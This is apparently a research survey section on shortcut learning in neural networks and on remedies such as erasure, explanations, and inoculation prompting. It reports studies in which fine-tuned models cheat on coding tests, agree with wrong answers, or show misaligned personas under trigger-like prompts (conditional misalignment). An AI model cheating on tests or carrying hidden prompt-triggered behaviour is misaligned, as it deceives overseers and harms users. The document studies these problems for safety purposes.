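The tint experiment had many counterexamples, since half of the training images had random tints. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduced that share to 10%, pretrained models did show some effective robustness, perhaps because they extrapolated better from the few randomly tinted images. They give a similar explanation for a 2020 finding by Tu and colleagues that pretrained language models generalised better from a small number of counterexamples. Pretraining thus seems to help models learn from a few counterexamples, but to add little when there are many.

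A result from the celebrity photographs, where gender is the shortcut for blond hair, fits this account less well. Only 2% of the men are blond, yet a pretrained model fine-tuned on the whole set had little effective robustness. Pretraining on a wide range of photographs may make both gender and hair colour easier to extract, so that the ratio between them hardly changes. In MSGS, even models with little pretraining could detect surface features such as title case, so further pretraining had more room to make the linguistic target easier to extract.

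Pretraining can create a sensitivity that the fine-tuning data alone would not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an image classifier that was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which were a class in its pretraining data but not in its fine-tuning data. A classifier trained only on the fine-tuning data wasn't particularly sensitive to them.

Pretraining worked best together with better data. The researchers edited photographs of women, changing blond hair to another colour and other colours to blond, so that only hair colour predicted the label. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on the entire original dataset. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more of them to match the pretrained model's accuracy. On satellite photographs, pretraining and last-layer retraining mostly corrected different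 errors, and using both gave the highest effective robustness.

These experiments can't show that extractability is the cause, because pretraining changes many things at once. Intermediate training, a shorter stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, would allow a cleaner test. Lovering and colleagues suggested parsing as the intermediate task. Researchers could train one copy of a model on parsing and another on an unrelated task for the same length of time. They could then measure both features' description lengths and the threshold rate in each copy. If the threshold rate fell only where relative extractability had risen, and by about the amount expected from other pairs of features, extractability would be the most likely cause.

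### Masking or erasing the shortcut

Masking removes the shortcut from the input. It works for a watermark or an image background, as in the bird photographs of Hermann and colleagues, but is much harder for a shortcut such as word overlap, because removing the overlap changes the sentences.

Erasure removes the shortcut from the model's representation instead. Cruz and colleagues suggest it as a remedy, along with choosing pretraining data that encourages the desired features, but they tested neither. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. A simple version of erasure works as follows:

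1. Average the activations over examples with the shortcut and over examples without it, keeping the target equally common in both groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives the shortcut's direction, $v$.
3. Replace each activation $h$ with $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$, which has no component in that direction.
4. Train the classifier on the altered activations.

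The Redwood researchers' algebra for linear probes gives a rough estimate of the effect of erasure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut's squared size is 4 and the target's is 1, so a probe trained on confounded data follows the shortcut by a margin of 1.5. Erasure reduces the shortcut's size to zero. It also removes the part of the target that lies along the shortcut's direction, so if the cosine between the two directions is $c$, the target keeps a fraction $1-c^2$ of its squared size.

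| Cosine between the features | Target's squared size after erasure | Margin in favour of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The probe now follows the target in every case, but the target's signal weakens when the features overlap heavily. In real networks, removing one direction leaves any trace of the shortcut that a nonlinear classifier could detect, and if the label partly depends on the shortcut, as it does with word overlap, erasure also removes information the model needs.

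Complete erasure is a poor test of whether extractability has a causal effect, since a model can't use a feature it can't detect. Removing only part of the shortcut's direction would be more informative. If the number of counterexamples needed fell steadily as more of that direction was removed, that would be good evidence of a causal effect.

### Explanations as training data

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, tested whether a model can learn from explanations which feature matters when its examples are ambiguous. Each input was a sequence of 20 numbers, and RoBERTa had to decide which of two numbers occurred more often. The first two numbers in the sequence determined which pair to count. For example, a first number of 962 stood for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and a second number of 1 meant that only the first pair mattered. The counts of the other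 pair served as the shortcut.

Each explanation listed the code and its four numbers. The model retrieved explanations given for earlier examples and read them together with the new sequence. With 5,000 training examples and 500 different codes, retrieving explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to over 98%. Without explanations, ten times as many examples gave only 87%. In these experiments, the two counts agreed only half the time, so the shortcut was useless.

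When the two counts always agreed in training, explanations didn't help, even if each contained only the two numbers that mattered. Accuracy was about 75% on test data where the counts agreed half of the time, which is what a model would score by answering yes whenever either count favours yes. More surprisingly, these two-number explanations also failed when the shortcut was useless in training. Hase and Bansal suggest that nothing led the model to treat two extra numbers at the end of a sequence as an instruction.

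Differences in extractability can't explain these failures, because both pairs were equally easy to count. The model also had to identify which count mattered, and measuring the description length of each count alone would leave out that step. Explanations also brought no improvement on three existing datasets, including one of natural language inference. A useful explanation has to contain information the model doesn't already have, in a form it can interpret.

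### Naming the intended feature

Because current language models can interpret many instructions in ordinary language, the Redwood researchers described the intended feature in the prompt and trained the classifier on the same confounded data. In one prompt, they told the model to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. They compared the results with those for a neutral prompt of the same form.

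In fine-tuning, naming a feature made the classifier rely on it more in the large majority of 1,326 tests. Naming usually helped when the classifier had been favouring a different feature, which is when a developer would need it. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, probably because its reliance on them had little room to increase. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for lying.

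Results from the probe that averaged activations over the passage barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction apparently changed how the model answered but not how it represented the text. An instruction can therefore change which feature determines the answer while leaving the features about as easy to extract from the passage.

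This is evidence that extractability from the passage isn't the only cause, but it doesn't necessarily count against the two-factor hypothesis, which concerns how quickly the whole network learns a feature. An instruction might well speed up that learning. Measuring description lengths with and without the instruction would show whether it does.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting takes nearly the opposite approach. The developer tells the model during training to show the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before using the model. Two groups published the method under this name in October 2025.

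Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. The procedure was:

1. Write an instruction that describes the shortcut, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
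2. Add it to every training prompt, without changing the reviews or ratings.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Test it without the instruction.

The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt between training and testing.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Changing one sentence in the prompts changed which of the two perfectly correlated traits the model kept, even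 though the training data contained no counterexamples.

Both papers explain this by the gap between what the model already does and what the training data reward. If the instruction already produces the unwanted behaviour, training has little reason to make it permanent. Wichers and colleagues express this as

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are how often the behaviour appears without the instruction, before and after training. $T_{\text{data}}$ is how often it appears in the training responses, and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is how often the instruction produces it in the untrained model. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is removed, and it was close to 1 in a small test.

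Suppose $k$ is 1, the behaviour starts at 5%, and 90% of the training responses show it. Ordinary training would raise it to 90%, while training with an instruction that already produces the behaviour 80% of the time would raise it only to 15%.

In the restaurant task, the more strongly an instruction made the untrained model use the shortcut, the better it worked as inoculation during training, with a correlation of 0.90. In three other tasks, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. This rule failed for one model that had not been trained to follow instructions. No instruction made that model cheat on coding tests before training, so the rule predicted no benefit, but inoculation still reduced cheating. Perhaps the model learned during training to cheat only when told to.

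Tan and colleagues also used a form of intermediate training. They first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction about capitals. Earlier training can therefore change how a model generalises from the same responses, but this experiment changed the meaning of a prompt rather than how easy a feature was to extract.

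Inoculation seems to contradict the two-factor hypothesis because the instruction makes the shortcut easier to use during training. When the developer later removes the instruction, the shortcut loses most of this advantage. The instruction also reduces the errors that would otherwise train the model to use the shortcut, much as a learned shortcut reduces the gradient for the target in gradient starvation. So whether a model adopts a feature depends partly on how much its weights have to change to fit the data, and also on how easily it can detect the feature.

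### When inoculation fails

The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance and find an instruction that produces it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tested harmful behaviour such as bad medical advice, found that instructions often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. Asking the model to play a villain worked better. Small changes in wording can matter. Wichers and colleagues reduced a model's agreement with wrong answers by telling it to "behave" as if the user was correct, but telling it to "respond" that way worked far less well. Preliminary results suggest that longer training weakens the effect.

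Inoculation can also suppress a trait the developer wants. In one test, the training responses were both playful and empathetic, and inoculating against playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the instruction to be playful produced both traits. Inoculating against brevity worked well when the wanted trait was playfulness, because brief responses aren't especially playful.

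The most serious problem is that the instruction can itself become a shortcut. It accompanies every example of the unwanted behaviour, so the model may learn to show that behaviour whenever a prompt resembles the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts in the same format. The researchers then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of responses. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Rates were also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

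The two-factor hypothesis would predict such errors if the words in a prompt are easier to extract than its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented token. Negating the prompt, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still produced the unwanted behaviour.

Training a model on its own responses can reduce the problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt. It gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training responses, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. However, training on its own responses made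 little difference for Qwen3-32B.

Counterexamples to the new shortcut also help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes pairing the inoculation prompt with some examples of good behaviour, so that the prompt no longer always appears with bad behaviour. This substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour under that prompt, but a substantial amount remained. Inoculation can therefore reduce the need for counterexamples to the original shortcut but create a need for counterexamples to the prompt.

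### Which strategy suits which case

The relation between extractability and evidence suggests when each strategy should help. For strategies that use instructions, the table also lists conditions that the relation doesn't cover.

| Strategy | When it should help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make the target more prominent | The two features are close in strength | Little effect on a dominant shortcut |
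| Pretrain or use intermediate training | The new data make the target easier but not the shortcut, and counterexamples are rare or absent | The shortcut becomes easier too |
| Mask the shortcut in the input | The shortcut is known and separate from the target | Another shortcut takes its place |
| Erase the shortcut from the representation | The two features overlap little, and the label doesn't depend on the shortcut | The target becomes fainter |
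| Supply explanations as data | The target is hard to infer from examples, and the model can interpret the explanation | The model treats the explanation as more input |
| Name the intended feature | The instruction helps the model learn a target it can already detect | Little effect on probes |
| Name the unwanted behaviour | The instruction produces the shortcut behaviour but not the target behaviour | Similar prompts bring the behaviour back |
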